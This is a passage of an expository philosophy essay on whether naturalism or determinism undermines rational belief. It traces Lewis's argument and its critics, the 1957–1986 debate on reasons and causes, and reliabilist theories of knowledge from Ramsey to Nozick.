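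The comparison with hearing works better for the naturalist than for Lewis. When you hear a church bell, a complete physical explanation of your experience runs from the bell through the air and the ear to the brain. You still hear the bell, because it is part of that explanation. The noise in your head when you have a cold isn't hearing, because no outside noise is part of its explanation. Inference is harder to explain this way, since the fact that a conclusion follows from some premises doesn't send a physical signal to the brain as a bell does. But Lewis has the same problem, and he says little about how a truth determines a thought beyond that it does so in "a unique mode".

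### Responses and insight

The revised chapter also contains a new argument about evolution. Lewis says naturalists believe that our ancestors' mental lives once consisted only of responses to stimuli. Natural selection could eliminate harmful responses and encourage useful ones, but he finds it inconceivable that this could turn a response into an insight. Human eyes respond to light far more usefully than the light-sensitive spot of a simple organism, but the people who know most about light are those who have studied physics, whatever their eyesight. Lewis even suggests that creatures that felt pleasure only in useful things and aversion only to dangerous ones, always to the right degree, might survive as well as we do without reasoning.

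Lewis also says that expecting something because of past experience is not yet inference. A man who has often found fire where he saw smoke will come to expect fire, just as people expected all swans to be white until they saw a black one. The man begins to reason when he concludes that smoke and fire are probably connected and tries to find out how.

Lewis is right that an expectation differs from an understanding of why it holds. But his example of eyesight shows only that better eyes don't amount to knowledge of light, not that selection could never produce animals that experiment. The man who investigates smoke differs from the man who merely expects fire partly because he looks for exceptions and tests explanations. Lewis gives no reason why these abilities could not have developed gradually from simpler ones. Whether selection would favour true beliefs is a separate question, which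 Alvin Plantinga later used in an argument of his own. *The Self-Defeat of Naturalism* points out that Plantinga's argument applies only to naturalists who believe in evolution.

### What Anscombe said about the revision

In 1981 Anscombe wrote that her criticisms of the first version of Lewis's chapter still seemed just, but that she had not recognized how deep the problem was when she made them. She found the new chapter "much less slick" and more serious, but complained that Lewis had returned to the idea of a "full explanation" without examining it and had not explored the act of knowing, on which his whole case depended. Still, she thought that nobody had yet answered his question about what grounds have to do with the actual occurrence of a belief.

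Anscombe did not come to accept Lewis's conclusion. In her 1985 talk, by Bassham's account, she called his idea of a conclusion determined only by the truth it knows "damnably obscure". She also held that even strict naturalists can consistently believe that people reason, and that the issue of causal determination was irrelevant. She did credit Lewis with raising a real puzzle about how logical grounds can cause anyone to draw a conclusion.

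### The argument revived

The American philosophers Victor Reppert and William Hasker built on this puzzle. They argue that someone who holds a belief by inference must hold it because she sees that the premises support it. According to Reppert, her acceptance of the premises must help cause her acceptance of the conclusion, and must do so because of the premises' content. Her grasp of the logical connection must also play a part. The man who mentions the muzzle but really believes out of fear does not meet these conditions, even if the reason he gives is good.

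Leadership University's *Lewis on Naturalism*, a set of lecture notes, puts the revised argument in a form that makes its weakest point easy to find:

1. If anyone knows that naturalism is true, or knows anything else, then human inference must be reasonable in general.
2. If the presence or absence of rational grounds has no causal influence on people's inferences, then human inference is not reasonable in general.
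3. If naturalism is true, the presence or absence of rational grounds has no such influence.

It follows that if naturalism is true, nobody knows that it is. Most naturalists could accept the first two premises, so the dispute is about the third.

In *The Emergent Self* (1999), Hasker's case for a premise like the third relies on the causal closure of the physical, the doctrine that Swinburne attacks. Hasker argues that if physical events have only physical causes, nobody ever accepts a belief because good reasons support it, since the physical causes would have been enough whatever the person understood. He holds that brains generate minds, which then have causal powers of their own, and does not infer that minds enter nature from outside.

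### The naturalist's answer

The best reply to premise 3 is that seeing the force of an argument happens in a brain. According to an article from Internet Infidels, Lewis overlooked the possibility that thinking is a physical, causal process that differs greatly in character from all the others. If so, explaining a belief by neural processes doesn't compete with explaining it by insight. In Anscombe's example, the bullet and the act of will are separate, and either might have killed the man. But if a woman's insight is a process in her brain, or depends on one so closely that she could not have lacked the insight unless her brain had been different, then the physical causes of her belief don't prevent the insight from helping to produce it.

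This also suggests how a lack of grounds could prevent a belief. A woman who hears that all trains from platform 2 stop at York, and that hers leaves from platform 2, will conclude that hers stops at York. She won't conclude this if she hears "some trains" instead of "all trains". Her belief depends on whether the premises support it, and it can do so even if every step in her brain obeys the laws of physics.

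Peter van Inwagen, who isn't a naturalist either, reached a similar verdict in *C. S. Lewis's Argument against Naturalism* (2011). He concluded that Lewis had failed to show that naturalism would leave us with no beliefs based on reasoning. Van Inwagen imagines three answers to the question of why you think the Earth is round:

- The Earth's shadow on the moon always has a circular edge, and only a sphere casts such a shadow from every angle.
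- Your parents and teachers drummed it into you.
- Given the distant past and the laws of physics, you were bound to think so.

The second answer plausibly excludes the first. Lewis needs the third to exclude the first as well, which is much less plausible. The distant past may have led to your belief by way of your thinking about the shadow, just as it may have led to a broken window by way of a stone.

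Reppert and Hasker can still ask whether a thought's meaning has any effect. A vending machine accepts a coin because of its size and weight, and the fact that the coin is legal tender has no effect inside the machine. Perhaps neurons likewise respond only to electrical and chemical signals, and a thought's meaning has no effect. A naturalist can reply that the manufacturer chose that size and weight because legal coins have them, and that learning has similarly shaped the woman's brain so that hearing "all" and hearing "some" have different effects. Meaning would then help to explain why her brain works as it does.

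This account is only an outline. Reppert complains that Anscombe never explained how reasons fit into the naturalist's picture of what exists. Saying that mental states depend on physical ones doesn't help much, because it asserts the connection without explaining it. But the lack of an explanation doesn't establish premise 3, which says that rational grounds would have *no* influence if naturalism were true.

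Smilde reports that Reppert distinguishes an argument that threatens naturalists with scepticism from a more modest argument about the best explanation, and prefers the second. The modest version assumes that people reason successfully and asks which view of the world best explains this. Smilde thinks Lewis had already moved in this direction in his revision. This version is easier to defend, but it no longer implies that naturalists lack knowledge, because it assumes they can reason. It also requires naturalism's opponents to offer a better explanation. Lewis held that human reason ultimately comes from a self-existent Reason, namely God. That might explain where the ability came from, but it doesn't explain how seeing a ground for a belief leads someone to hold it.

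### Whether the argument needs determinism

Van Inwagen says that Lewis's argument assumes that naturalism implies determinism, which few naturalists now accept, because determinism is false on the most popular interpretation of quantum mechanics. Lewis knew about this interpretation, but he held that if particles really moved at random, their movements would not be part of nature, and he called them "sub-natural". This makes determinism part of naturalism by definition, which excludes most people who call themselves naturalists.

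One argument for Lewis's conclusion depends on determinism. According to this argument, your reasoning explains nothing because the state of the world long before anyone had reasoned already settled what you now believe. If some events since then happened by chance, that early state did not settle your belief. Hasker's argument for the same conclusion does not need determinism, because it relies on causal closure, which could be true even if some physical causes produce their effects only with a certain probability.

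Determinism could also be true in a world where the revived argument does not apply. Immaterial minds, for example, might be governed by strict laws, one of which is that a mind which clearly sees that its premises prove a conclusion always accepts it. These minds could not have thought otherwise in the circumstances, yet they would believe their conclusions because they saw the grounds for them, as Reppert and Hasker require. Lewis could hardly object, since he wrote in 1947 that each step in an argument depends on the one before it and is "all the better for doing so", and his 1960 account of knowledge requires the truth to *determine* the act of knowing. His complaint was about what determines our beliefs, and it would not apply to these minds.

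## Reasons, causes and calculating machines: the debate of 1957 to 1986

Anscombe thought that nobody had explained what a person's grounds for a belief have to do with the belief's occurring. Academic philosophers debated this at length over the next few decades, mostly in papers on determinism. In *Determinism, Freedom, and Self-Referential Arguments*, Boyle, Grisez and Tollefsen (1972) list seventeen works in which writers argued that determinism somehow refutes or defeats itself. Nine date from 1957 or later, starting with an article by Alasdair MacIntyre.

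### Malcolm's man on the ladder

Norman Malcolm, a student of Wittgenstein who taught at Cornell, argued that a complete explanation of behaviour in terms of nerves and muscles would leave no role for reasons in explaining it. In *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, Malcolm (1968) imagines a finished science of the nervous system. Its laws have the form "whenever an organism of this structure is in this neural state, it makes this movement". Together they predict every movement of a human body except those caused by outside forces, such as someone pushing your arm up. The laws include nothing about what anybody wants or intends. Malcolm uses "mechanism" for the view that some such theory is true of us.

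Suppose the wind blows a man's hat onto a roof, and he climbs a ladder to get it. We would normally say he climbed because he wanted his hat and believed he had to climb to get it. But according to the imagined theory, his neural states were sufficient for every movement he made. Malcolm infers that the man would have climbed the ladder in exactly the same way even if he had not intended to get his hat, so the intention does not explain the climb.

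Malcolm denies that the neural explanation is simply a deeper account of the same thing, because the link between intention and action is a matter of meaning. Suppose a man wants his hat, thinks he must climb a ladder to get it, and has no reason to hold back, such as a fear of heights or a worry that someone will take the ladder away. If he still doesn't climb, we would deny that he really wanted the hat. The principle linking intention and action isn't a law of nature, so laws about neurons can neither underlie it nor refute it. They could only show that it never applies to anyone because nobody has any intentions, which Malcolm thinks mechanists have to accept.

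Two paradoxes follow. The first is that asserting something requires uttering a sentence intentionally, so if mechanism is true, nobody asserts anything, including mechanism. Malcolm compares this with "I am unconscious", which I can't truly assert, although you can truly assert it of me. Nobody at all could truly assert mechanism. The second paradox is closer to the question of knowledge. Someone who never says or does anything for a reason cannot have rational grounds for asserting mechanism, or anything else. Malcolm does not conclude that mechanism is false, and he grants that the universe might have contained only organisms whose every movement had a neural explanation of this kind.

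Both paradoxes depend on Malcolm's doubtful inference about the ladder. If a neural state was sufficient for the climb, then the man climbs whenever he is in that state. It doesn't follow that he would have climbed even if he had not wanted his hat, because he might then have been in a different state. Malcolm himself compares the body to a petrol engine. The motions of the gas molecules in a cylinder are sufficient to move the piston, but it doesn't follow that the piston would have moved even if the gas had been under no pressure, because the molecules would then have been moving differently.

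Malcolm expected a reply like this from philosophers who think that an intention is a brain state. He answered that their view makes no sense, since verifying it would require us to find out whether an intention has a location in the brain. He also considered epiphenomenalism, the view that a brain state causes both the intention and the movement, while the intention causes nothing. He objected that this would allow a world in which everyone always did the opposite of what they intended. That may be a good reason to reject epiphenomenalism, but it doesn't make the inference valid. We can block the inference just by saying that the man could not have lacked his intention without some difference in his brain.

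Another of Malcolm's examples shows why his conclusion is appealing. He imagines a small boy running after a ball, and a technician who can predict exactly how the boy will move while ignoring where the ball is, or can even control the boy by altering his nervous system. If the technician is in control, the boy will run whether or not there is a ball. But in the ordinary case, light from the ball enters the boy's eyes and changes the neural states the technician uses to predict his movements, so the technician can ignore the ball only because the boy's brain has already responded to it.

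Malcolm, who thanked Anscombe for her criticisms, admitted in a postscript that he was not entirely convinced and did not think he had proved that the two kinds of explanation exclude each other. He had noticed that speech stops seeming like speech when we picture neurons causing the sounds, especially if we imagine a technician controlling the neurons, but he wasn't sure whether this impression came from a misleading picture.

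### Davidson: reasons as causes

Donald Davidson had argued in 1963, in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", that a person's reasons for an action are among its causes. His main argument was that people can have a good reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose a woman buys a bun from a struggling bakery. She would like to keep the bakery open, but she buys the bun only because she is hungry. On Davidson's account, this is true because her hunger caused the purchase and her concern for the bakery did not. The same distinction applies to beliefs. The frightened man mentions the dog's muzzle, but he would have been just as certain without it.

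Davidson later pointed out that causation is not quite enough. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that he could do this by letting go. The thought so unnerves him that he loses his grip. His desire and belief caused his hand to open, but he didn't let go for that reason. Similarly, evidence might shock a juror so badly that she faints, hits her head and wakes up convinced that the defendant is guilty, but she would not believe it on the basis of the evidence. Davidson doubted that anyone could state in general what the right sort of causal route is. That is a gap in his theory, but libertarians who think that evidence influences belief have the same gap, since they too must distinguish the juror who weighs the evidence from the one who faints.

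In "Mental Events" (1970), Davidson argued that every mental event with physical causes or effects is a physical event. On this view, the man's wanting his hat and a certain event in his brain are one event under two descriptions. There would then be only one cause, which would remove the competition that troubled Malcolm.

Critics replied that the event might have its effects only because of its physical features. In 1982 Ted Honderich gave the example of green pears on a scale, which move the pointer because of their weight, not their color. Similarly, a brain event that is a desire for a hat might move the man's legs only because of its electrical properties.

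The two cases differ because painting the pears red does not move the pointer, whereas convincing the man that his hat is in the garage sends him there. The critic can say that convincing him changed his brain, and that his brain then moved him. Whether his belief had any effect depends on how closely beliefs and brain states are connected. In *Physical causes and rational belief*, Victor Reppert argues that physicalists can escape the charge of self-refutation only if the connection is stronger than a law of nature, so that a difference in belief without a physical difference is impossible. If the connection were only a law, we could imagine the same brain process moving the man's legs without any belief, which suggests that the belief does nothing. With the stronger connection, that process could not have occurred without the belief. Reppert still thinks the physicalist's position faces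 many difficulties, and physicalists do need to explain why the connection should be so strong.

### Jordan's dilemma

James Jordan's "Determinism's Dilemma" (1969) is about whether anyone could check a determined belief. In *Is Determinism Self-Refuting?* (1987), Boyle calls it the most persuasive version of the argument he knows, though he admits that such arguments have "the appearance of sophistry".

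Jordan accepts that rational judgments have necessary causal conditions, as nobody can reason without a working brain. He objects to the claim that they have *sufficient* ones, which guarantee that a person will judge as he or she does. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. To show that we ought to accept this claim, someone would have to produce evidence, see that it is trustworthy, and recognise that it supports the claim by a sound principle of inference.
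2. But if the claim is true, causes settle whether anyone believes it. They also settle which evidence people trust and which principles of inference they accept.
3. Those causes have "no assured congruence" with the merits of the claim or with the standards of good argument.
4. A complete statement of the causes would not mention anyone's recognising that the reasoning meets those standards. So this recognition either has no effect or never occurs.
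5. People may still believe something true, but only through happy circumstances and never through reasoned investigation.
6. All this applies to any argument for determinism, so nobody can know that such an argument is sound.

Step 2 makes the argument so sweeping. If you suspect you have made a mistake, you can look at the evidence again, but your second look will have causes just as your first did. Jordan thinks this puts everyone in the position of Sam, whose checking DeVille's machine controlled.

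The argument goes wrong at steps 3 and 4. Jordan says that the causes of our beliefs "logically need not be, and quite probably are not" relevant to whether the beliefs are true. The first claim is correct, but it doesn't show that our beliefs are unreliable. Logically, the mercury in a thermometer need not rise when the room gets warmer, but it does. The second claim would be serious if it were true, but it doesn't follow from determinism. Jordan would need evidence about what actually causes people's beliefs. Step 4 fails because a process can occur without being named in a list of its physical causes. A complete list of the chemical reactions in your stomach might not include the word "digestion", but you would still be digesting your lunch. In the same way, a list of physical causes could leave out the word "recognition" even though recognition was taking place.

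### Grünbaum: evidence as a cause

The philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum had answered this type of argument in 1953, and again in 1971. Boyle and colleagues quote his later version against Jordan. Grünbaum thinks that people who argue like Jordan confuse causation with compulsion. When a woman looks out of the window, sees rain and comes to believe that it is raining, her belief has a cause, but nothing has forced it on her against her judgment. The decisive cause may have been her awareness of the evidence. True and false beliefs both have causes, Grünbaum says, so warranted beliefs must differ from unwarranted ones in the kind of causes they have. A belief is warranted when a person holds it because they are aware of evidence that supports it.

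This answers step 3 of Jordan's argument. Jordan claims that determinism implies that we never believe anything through reasoned investigation. To refute this, Grünbaum need only describe how a determined belief could come from investigation. He does not have to prove that many of our beliefs do. Boyle and colleagues conclude that Jordan assumes what he needs to prove, namely that good reasons cannot be among the causes that determine belief.

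Grünbaum also attacked indeterminism. If nothing definite caused a belief, he argued, we would have no reason to accept it as a correct description of the world over some other belief picked arbitrarily. He even claimed that only determinism gives us a basis for thinking that our judgments may be true. This claim is too strong, because a source can be reliable without being deterministic. A smoke alarm that has a 99 per cent chance of going off when there is smoke, and almost no chance otherwise, is a good source of information even if its rare failures are due to pure chance. Evidence could likewise make us very likely to form a belief without guaranteeing that we do.

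Still, Grünbaum's challenge is awkward for Jordan. Suppose the woman at the window sees the rain clearly, understands what she sees and is paying attention, but none of this guarantees that she will believe it is raining. It is hard to see how the lack of a guarantee makes her beliefs more accurate. Jordan might say that the woman settles the matter herself by recognising how good her evidence is. But if her recognition settles it, her belief has a sufficient cause after all, and it is the one Grünbaum described.

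### Ayer's calculating machine and its builder

In *The Concept of a Person* (1963), the British philosopher A. J. Ayer argued that a man can believe something because of processes in his brain and also because of his rational grounds for it. He said that the word "because" has a different sense in each case, and that neither explanation excludes the other. He gave the example of a calculating machine, as Haldane had in 1954. Causes explain everything the machine does, but its operations can still be logically valid.

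Some of Ayer's opponents thought that causes and reasons exclude each other. Aaron Snyder argued in 1972, in a passage quoted in Knaster's *How the Self-Defeating Argument Against Determinism Defeats Itself* (1986), that if physically sufficient causes operated everywhere, they would leave "no room for the conceptual sufficiency of reasons". But physical and conceptual sufficiency are different. If a box contains seven packets of thirteen sweets and nothing else, that is conceptually sufficient for it to contain 91 sweets, meaning that the first statement cannot be true while the second is false. This holds whatever causes someone to count the sweets.

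Jordan replied to Ayer that people build calculating machines to conform to standards of correct calculation. We can rely on the machine because its builders knew arithmetic. Jordan argued that if human beings are determined too, nobody can tell whether their beliefs conform to any such standard, and when they make mistakes "they cannot recognize them".

A later example illustrates Jordan's point. Walter Pound (2018) started a forum discussion, *Is Determinism self-refuting?*, in which a commenter called Herg imagines two computers. One follows a valid rule and concludes from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "it rained" that the street is wet. The other follows a fallacious rule and concludes from the wet street that it rained. Both carry out their instructions perfectly. Herg concludes that computers are neither rational nor irrational, because they understand nothing. But the example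 also supports Jordan, since the second computer's instructions give it no way to discover that its rule is bad.

A calculator still gives 91 for 7 times 13 even if its designer died years ago. The designer arranged its parts so that the answer depends on the sum in the right way, and anything else that produced such an arrangement would do as well. Boyle and colleagues suggest that a determinist could appeal to the survival value of our capacity for reaching the truth. How far natural selection favours true beliefs is a hard question, but learning can also help produce such an arrangement. A child who thinks that seven eights are 54 and sets out that many plates for seven tables of eight will be two short. The child can learn from the shortage even if every step in the process is causally determined.

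This also shows how determined people could recognise their mistakes. A cashier adds a column of figures from top to bottom and then from bottom to top. If the totals differ, she knows she has made a mistake. Both additions had causes, but the check works as long as the same fault is unlikely to spoil both in the same way. The check was useless for Sam because DeVille's machine produced the answer and the check together. Jordan would have to show that every determined mind has a fault as thorough as this, and determinism alone gives no reason to think so.

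Jordan also complained that Ayer had changed the subject, because whether someone's reasons are adequate is a different question from how he could come to know that they are. Boyle and colleagues concede that Ayer may not have answered the argument on its own terms. I think they are partly right, because a calculator can get every sum right without knowing that it is reliable. But the cashier, unlike the calculator, can compare her results and change her mind about them.

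### Popper's dialogue on standards

Karl Popper revised Haldane's argument in *A Revised Form of J. B. S. Haldane's Refutation of Materialism*, a section of a 1977 book he wrote with the brain scientist John Eccles. The section is a dialogue between a physicalist and an "interactionist", who speaks for Popper. The interactionist believes that abstract things such as theories and the laws of logic are real and affect the physical world. Popper calls the physical world World 1 and the world of abstract things World 3.

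The interactionist starts, as Jordan did, from the fact that human minds designed computers to follow logic. The physicalist answers that natural selection, success and failure, and schooling have shaped our brains in much the same way. The interactionist accepts most of this, but asks what computers and brains fall short of when they sometimes make mistakes. It can't be other computers or logic books, since these can contain mistakes too. The physicalist says that they fall short of the standards that nearly all logicians are disposed to accept. The interactionist then asks whether logicians accept these standards because they are valid, or whether the standards are valid because logicians accept them. The natural answer is that logicians accept them because they are valid, but this seems to admit that there are abstract standards, which the physicalist denies.

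An inference is valid if no inference of the same form has true premises and a false conclusion. The physicalist tries to equate validity with usefulness, but a valid inference can be useless. For example, we can validly derive "1 = 1" from a highly informative theory, which is of no use to anyone. Nor can the physicalist define logic as whatever one particular computer does, because that computer might break down.

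Popper is right that "valid" does not mean "popular with logicians" or "useful". If a drug made every logician accept the inference from a wet street to rain, the inference would still be invalid, because a burst pipe could have wet the street. But a determinist can agree with this, and can hold that the truths of logic are abstract and timeless while the past and the laws of nature fix every event in anyone's brain. Adding random events to the physicalist's world would not help explain what makes an inference valid. So the dialogue counts against a materialism that has no place for abstract standards, not against determinism.

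Even against that materialism, Popper needs a further step to show that abstract standards have physical effects. He argues that the standards of logic must act on the physical world because conforming to them helps creatures survive. He adds that conformity to logic is not a purely physical property, because two physically very different computers can both conform, while a tiny physical difference can make one of them fail. But round wheels roll better than square ones, whether they are made of wood or steel, and their shape explains this without the abstract circle of geometry having any physical effect. A materialist can likewise explain why a brain reasons well by its physical structure, without supposing that the standards of logic act on it.

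Popper concluded that materialism might be true, but that it "has no right to claim that it can be supported by rational argument".

### Churchland's reply to Eccles and Popper

Eccles (1976), in *Brain and free will*, gives a much shorter argument that denying free will is neither rational nor logical. Either the person who denies it chose this response deliberately, which presupposes free will, or the denial is just an automatic reaction from a nervous system shaped by genes and conditioning. Eccles sees no point in arguing with a being that claims all its responses are reflexes.

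Patricia Churchland answered in *Mind* in 1981. Smith, in *Two Recent Self-Referential Arguments*, quotes her main point that if determinism is correct, it follows that "our reasoning and our reasoned behaviour is causally produced", not that we do not reason. Eccles offers only two options, free choice and reflex, but if determinism is true, most of what people do when they argue fits neither well. Your knee jerks when a doctor taps it, however good your reasons for keeping it still, whereas a person whose behaviour is determined may withdraw a claim because of a good objection.

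Churchland compared the argument to a vitalist's. A vitalist, who believes that living things contain a vital spirit, might tell an opponent, "You say there is no vital spirit. But then you aren't alive, so you can't be arguing with me." This fails because it assumes that life requires a vital spirit, which the opponent denies. Eccles similarly assumes that reasoning requires free will. The comparison shows that he has not proved his case, but it doesn't give the determinist an account of reasoning comparable to biologists' current account of life.

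Smith thinks Churchland misdescribed her opponents by taking them to hold that acting for a reason is uncaused behaviour. A libertarian can accept that free actions have causes and deny only that these causes are sufficient, as Jordan did. But Smith agrees with Churchland that the argument begs the question. He adds that the determinist does not also beg the question merely by stating that reasoning has causes, since a person can do so only by offering an argument.

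Writers disagree about whom Churchland was attacking. Smith takes her target to be Eccles, whereas Knaster lists her paper as a critique of Popper. The commenter SophistiCat, in the discussion that Walter Pound started, offers an explanation: Churchland quotes Eccles, but her references to the 1977 book are to Popper's part. Her objection fits Eccles better. He had said that a determined person merely reacts, and she answers that such a person may be reasoning. Popper had asked what makes reasoning correct, and saying that reasoning has causes doesn't answer that question.

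Popper replied in *Mind* in 1983. According to SophistiCat, he said that he had already dealt with Churchland's objection, but he had dealt with a different and rather weak one. That criticism seems a little unfair to Popper, because the physicalist in his dialogue does say that selection and learning have conditioned us to reason rationally, which is close to what Churchland says. But Popper had not shown that this reply fails for a determinist who accepts abstract standards.

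### Glassen and O'Hear

Popper had another argument, directed at determinism itself. O'Hear (1984), in *Reply to Glassen*, finds it in a 1972 book and, at greater length, in *The Open Universe* (1982). Popper argued that if physical determinism is true, natural laws necessitate everything that happens, including our acceptance of determinism. A belief is rational if we accept it because it meets rational standards. Popper held that we cannot accept a belief both because laws necessitate it and because it meets those standards, so we cannot rationally accept determinism.

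Anthony O'Hear had criticised this in a 1980 book on Popper, where he suggested that causes might determine some people to accept only positions supported by good arguments. Peter Glassen objected in a 1984 article, from which *Quote of the Day* (2012) reproduces a long passage. Glassen supposes that A, B and C are such people, and that D and everybody else are not. D could find out that A is one of them only by checking whether the positions A accepts are reasonably argued, and Glassen says that by hypothesis D can't do this. He adds that A, B and C couldn't be sure about themselves either, because physical causes, rather than any perception that the arguments are good, make them accept their positions.

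Glassen also asked who decides which positions are reasonably argued. If it is another determined being, the same question arises about that being, and so on without end. If it is someone who really grasps the force of arguments, then not everyone is determined in the way the physical determinist claims. Glassen suspected that O'Hear was picturing himself outside the deterministic system.

Glassen's hypothesis does not support what he says about D. Under the hypothesis, D is not someone who accepts *only* reasonably argued positions. D could still recognise a good argument much of the time, just as people who sometimes get their sums wrong can still catch other people's errors. Glassen's remark about A, B and C assumes that perceiving good reasons cannot itself be a physical cause, which is the point in dispute.

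O'Hear's reply concentrates on this assumption. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that all mental states are brain states. If a man reviews his beliefs and realises that one of them conflicts with his evidence, the brain state that constitutes this realisation then causes him to give the belief up. On this view, the brain state and his recognition that the belief was badly supported are the same cause.

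O'Hear also describes how D could identify the reliable people. D starts with statements on which the whole community agrees, such as reports of what everyone can observe. He then looks at who is best at predicting events, or at working out past events they did not witness. Finally, he examines how these successful people form their beliefs. Causes may determine every step, but D is still comparing beliefs with something other than his own opinions.

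This procedure works well for weather forecasters but much less well for philosophers. Nobody can check past theories of free will against agreed results, so D could learn that A is good at predicting storms and remain unsure whether to trust A about determinism. O'Hear allows for something like this when he says that a determinist might be determined to believe, wrongly, that his belief in determinism is rational. His claim against Popper and Glassen is that determinists can *mean* something by calling a belief rational, because they can distinguish causes that are relevant to its truth from causes such as brainwashing and prejudice.

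O'Hear thought that belief is not much like free action, so he did not rely on any general claim that free action is compatible with determinism. The better the evidence, the less choice we seem to have about what to believe. Descartes, whom Popper had cited as an ally, thought that a fully rational belief is one we cannot doubt when we grasp it clearly. O'Hear accepted that if determinism is true, it is in a sense not up to us whether we are rational. But this lack of control doesn't show that determined people never respond to evidence.

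### Knaster: turning the charge round

In a 1986 paper, Stephen Knaster held that the argument against determinism defeats itself. He assumed that people are free from causal compulsion only if they could have chosen or believed otherwise, and that introspection can give them evidence about whether they are free.

These assumptions could be a problem for a critic like Jordan. The critic says that if causes determine what we believe, we can't tell which beliefs are justified. So before she can rely on her own argument, she seems to need assurance that causes did not determine her to accept it. Feeling free to accept or reject each step would not be enough, because a determined person could have the same feeling and, on the critic's own view, couldn't tell whether to trust it.

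The critic can answer that she doesn't have to establish her freedom first. She can begin by trusting her reasoning, as everyone does, and then argue that determinists lose their right to this trust when they accept determinism. That is a fair reply, but they lose that right only if determined reasoning is untrustworthy, and the critic still has to give them a reason to believe it is.

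## Knowledge as the product of a reliable process

Anyone who calls determined reasoning untrustworthy needs some idea of what makes reasoning trustworthy. Reliabilists think this depends on how often the process behind a belief leads to true beliefs. Their view is a form of externalism, the position that people can have knowledge or justification because of facts they need not be aware of, such as the accuracy of their eyesight. Grünbaum argued that evidence can be among the causes of a belief. Reliabilists have tried to say exactly what kind of causal history or link to the facts a belief needs.

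### Ramsey's toadstools and Armstrong's thermometer

In his 1929 note *Knowledge*, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed that a belief is knowledge if it is true, the person is certain of it, and a reliable process produced it. The note appeared in 1931, after his death.

Tang (2025), in *Ramsey's Reliabilism*, finds a fuller version of the idea in an essay Ramsey wrote in 1926. Suppose a man concludes that a toadstool is unwholesome whenever he sees that it is yellow. Ramsey says it would be best for the man's confidence to match the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are unwholesome, so if 90 in 100 are, he should be 90 per cent confident. Ramsey thinks we praise or blame a single opinion because of the habit that produced it. He assesses the man's habit while granting that the man "is going to think always in the same way" about yellow toadstools, and doesn't ask whether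 he could have thought differently.

Other philosophers took up the idea decades later. In 1968 Peter Unger proposed that a person knows something if and only if it is not at all accidental that the person is right about it. This condition is close to step 4 of the argument against determinism. In 1973 David Armstrong gave a more precise condition for beliefs not inferred from other beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that such a belief is knowledge if it has properties that guarantee its truth through the laws of nature. Armstrong compared such a belief to the reading on a good thermometer. Given how the thermometer works, it could not read 20 degrees unless the temperature were 20 degrees.

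Haldane treated the laws governing his brain as a threat to his knowledge, but on Armstrong's account perceptual knowledge requires laws that link beliefs to facts. Determinism doesn't ensure that such laws hold.

### Goldman: from causes to processes

In 1967 Alvin Goldman proposed that a person knows something exactly when the fact itself is causally linked, in an appropriate way, to the person's believing it. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) places this proposal in a wider movement to explain philosophical concepts in causal terms. H. P. Grice, for example, had argued that you see a film star only if the star causes your visual experience in an appropriate way. If you are looking at a waxwork of the star, the star does not cause your experience in that way. So when Jordan argued that sufficient causes would prevent anyone from knowing that determinism is true, Goldman had already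 made a certain kind of cause a requirement for knowledge.

Robert Nozick raised two difficulties for causal theories of knowledge in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981; reprinted in part as Nozick 1988, in *Knowledge and Scepticism*). First, these theories don't suit mathematics, since the fact that 91 is not prime doesn't seem to cause anything. Second, a fact can cause a belief in the wrong way. Nozick imagines a man floating in a tank, oblivious to his surroundings, while psychologists stimulate his brain. They happen to give him the belief that he is floating in a tank and having his brain stimulated. His being in the tank is part of the cause of this belief, yet he doesn't know that it is true.

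Goldman had moved on by then. In "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979), he asked what justifies a belief, and answered by looking at the process that produced it. Good grounds do not justify a belief if they played no part in producing it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The frightened man who mentions the dog's muzzle, but would have been just as certain without it, is in this position. Goldman's theory has three main parts:

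- If a reliable process produces a belief without relying on other beliefs, as perception may do, the belief is justified.
- If the process does rely on other beliefs, as inference does, the new belief is justified provided that those beliefs are justified and the process is *conditionally* reliable, meaning that it tends to yield true beliefs when it starts from true ones.
- Either kind of belief can lose its justification if the person has a defeater, such as a warning from an expert that the lighting is misleading.

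Goldman deliberately left vague what proportion of the beliefs a process produces must be true for it to count as reliable, though it has to be well above half. He also wanted to explain justification without using words like "reason", "evidence" or "rational". This bears on the old objection that physical causes are not reasons. If Goldman is right, a physical process can justify a belief by being reliable, whether or not reasons appear in a description of its physics.

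### Nozick's tracking conditions

Nozick's theory of knowledge avoids causes and uses conditional statements about what the person would have believed. Someone, S, knows that p when:

1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were not true, S would not believe that p.
4. If p were true, S would believe that p.

When all four hold, Nozick says that the belief *tracks* the truth. To test condition 3, we consider the situations where p is false that are otherwise most like the actual one. Suppose you are driving through a region full of papier-mâché barns and happen to look at the only real one. You correctly believe that it is a barn, and the barn caused your belief. But if there had not been a real barn there, you might well have been looking at a fake and believed the same thing, so you don't know that it is a barn.

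Condition 4 requires that S believe p not only in the actual situation but also in slightly different ones where p is still true. The man in the tank satisfies condition 3, because if he weren't in the tank, nobody would be giving him the belief that he was. But he fails condition 4, because the psychologists could easily have given him some other belief while he floated there. Nozick also borrows a case from Gilbert Harman. Newspapers correctly report that a dictator has been killed, then print false denials that convince everyone who sees them. One person misses the denials and still believes the dictator was killed. Nozick denies that this person knows it, because he would have given up his belief if he had read the later papers.

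Nozick applies this to determinism at the start of his chapter on free will in *Philosophical Explanations*. He writes that it is desirable for our beliefs to track facts, and that causing them in a certain way does not undercut this and may even help. The problem of free will had led him to his theory of knowledge. He hoped that an action could be linked to something valuable the way knowledge is linked to truth, so that a determined action could still be worth having. He would have preferred a theory of undetermined choice but could not find a satisfactory one, and he called the determined kind "second best".

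A handout for a Harvard course, *Nozick on Free Will and Tracking Value* (2019), sets out Nozick's attempt to explain free will in terms of tracking value. Roughly, someone's action tracks rightness if the person would not do it if it weren't permitted, and would do it if it were mandatory. Causes can determine an action that meets both conditions. Nozick concluded that we might be happy for our actions to track rightness, but that this wasn't free will. The handout adds that nobody is tempted to think his theory of knowledge explains how beliefs can be free. Separating knowledge from freedom in this way suits hard determinists, who need people to have knowledge without free will, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks that knowledge requires freedom.

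### Why a determined belief can depend on the facts

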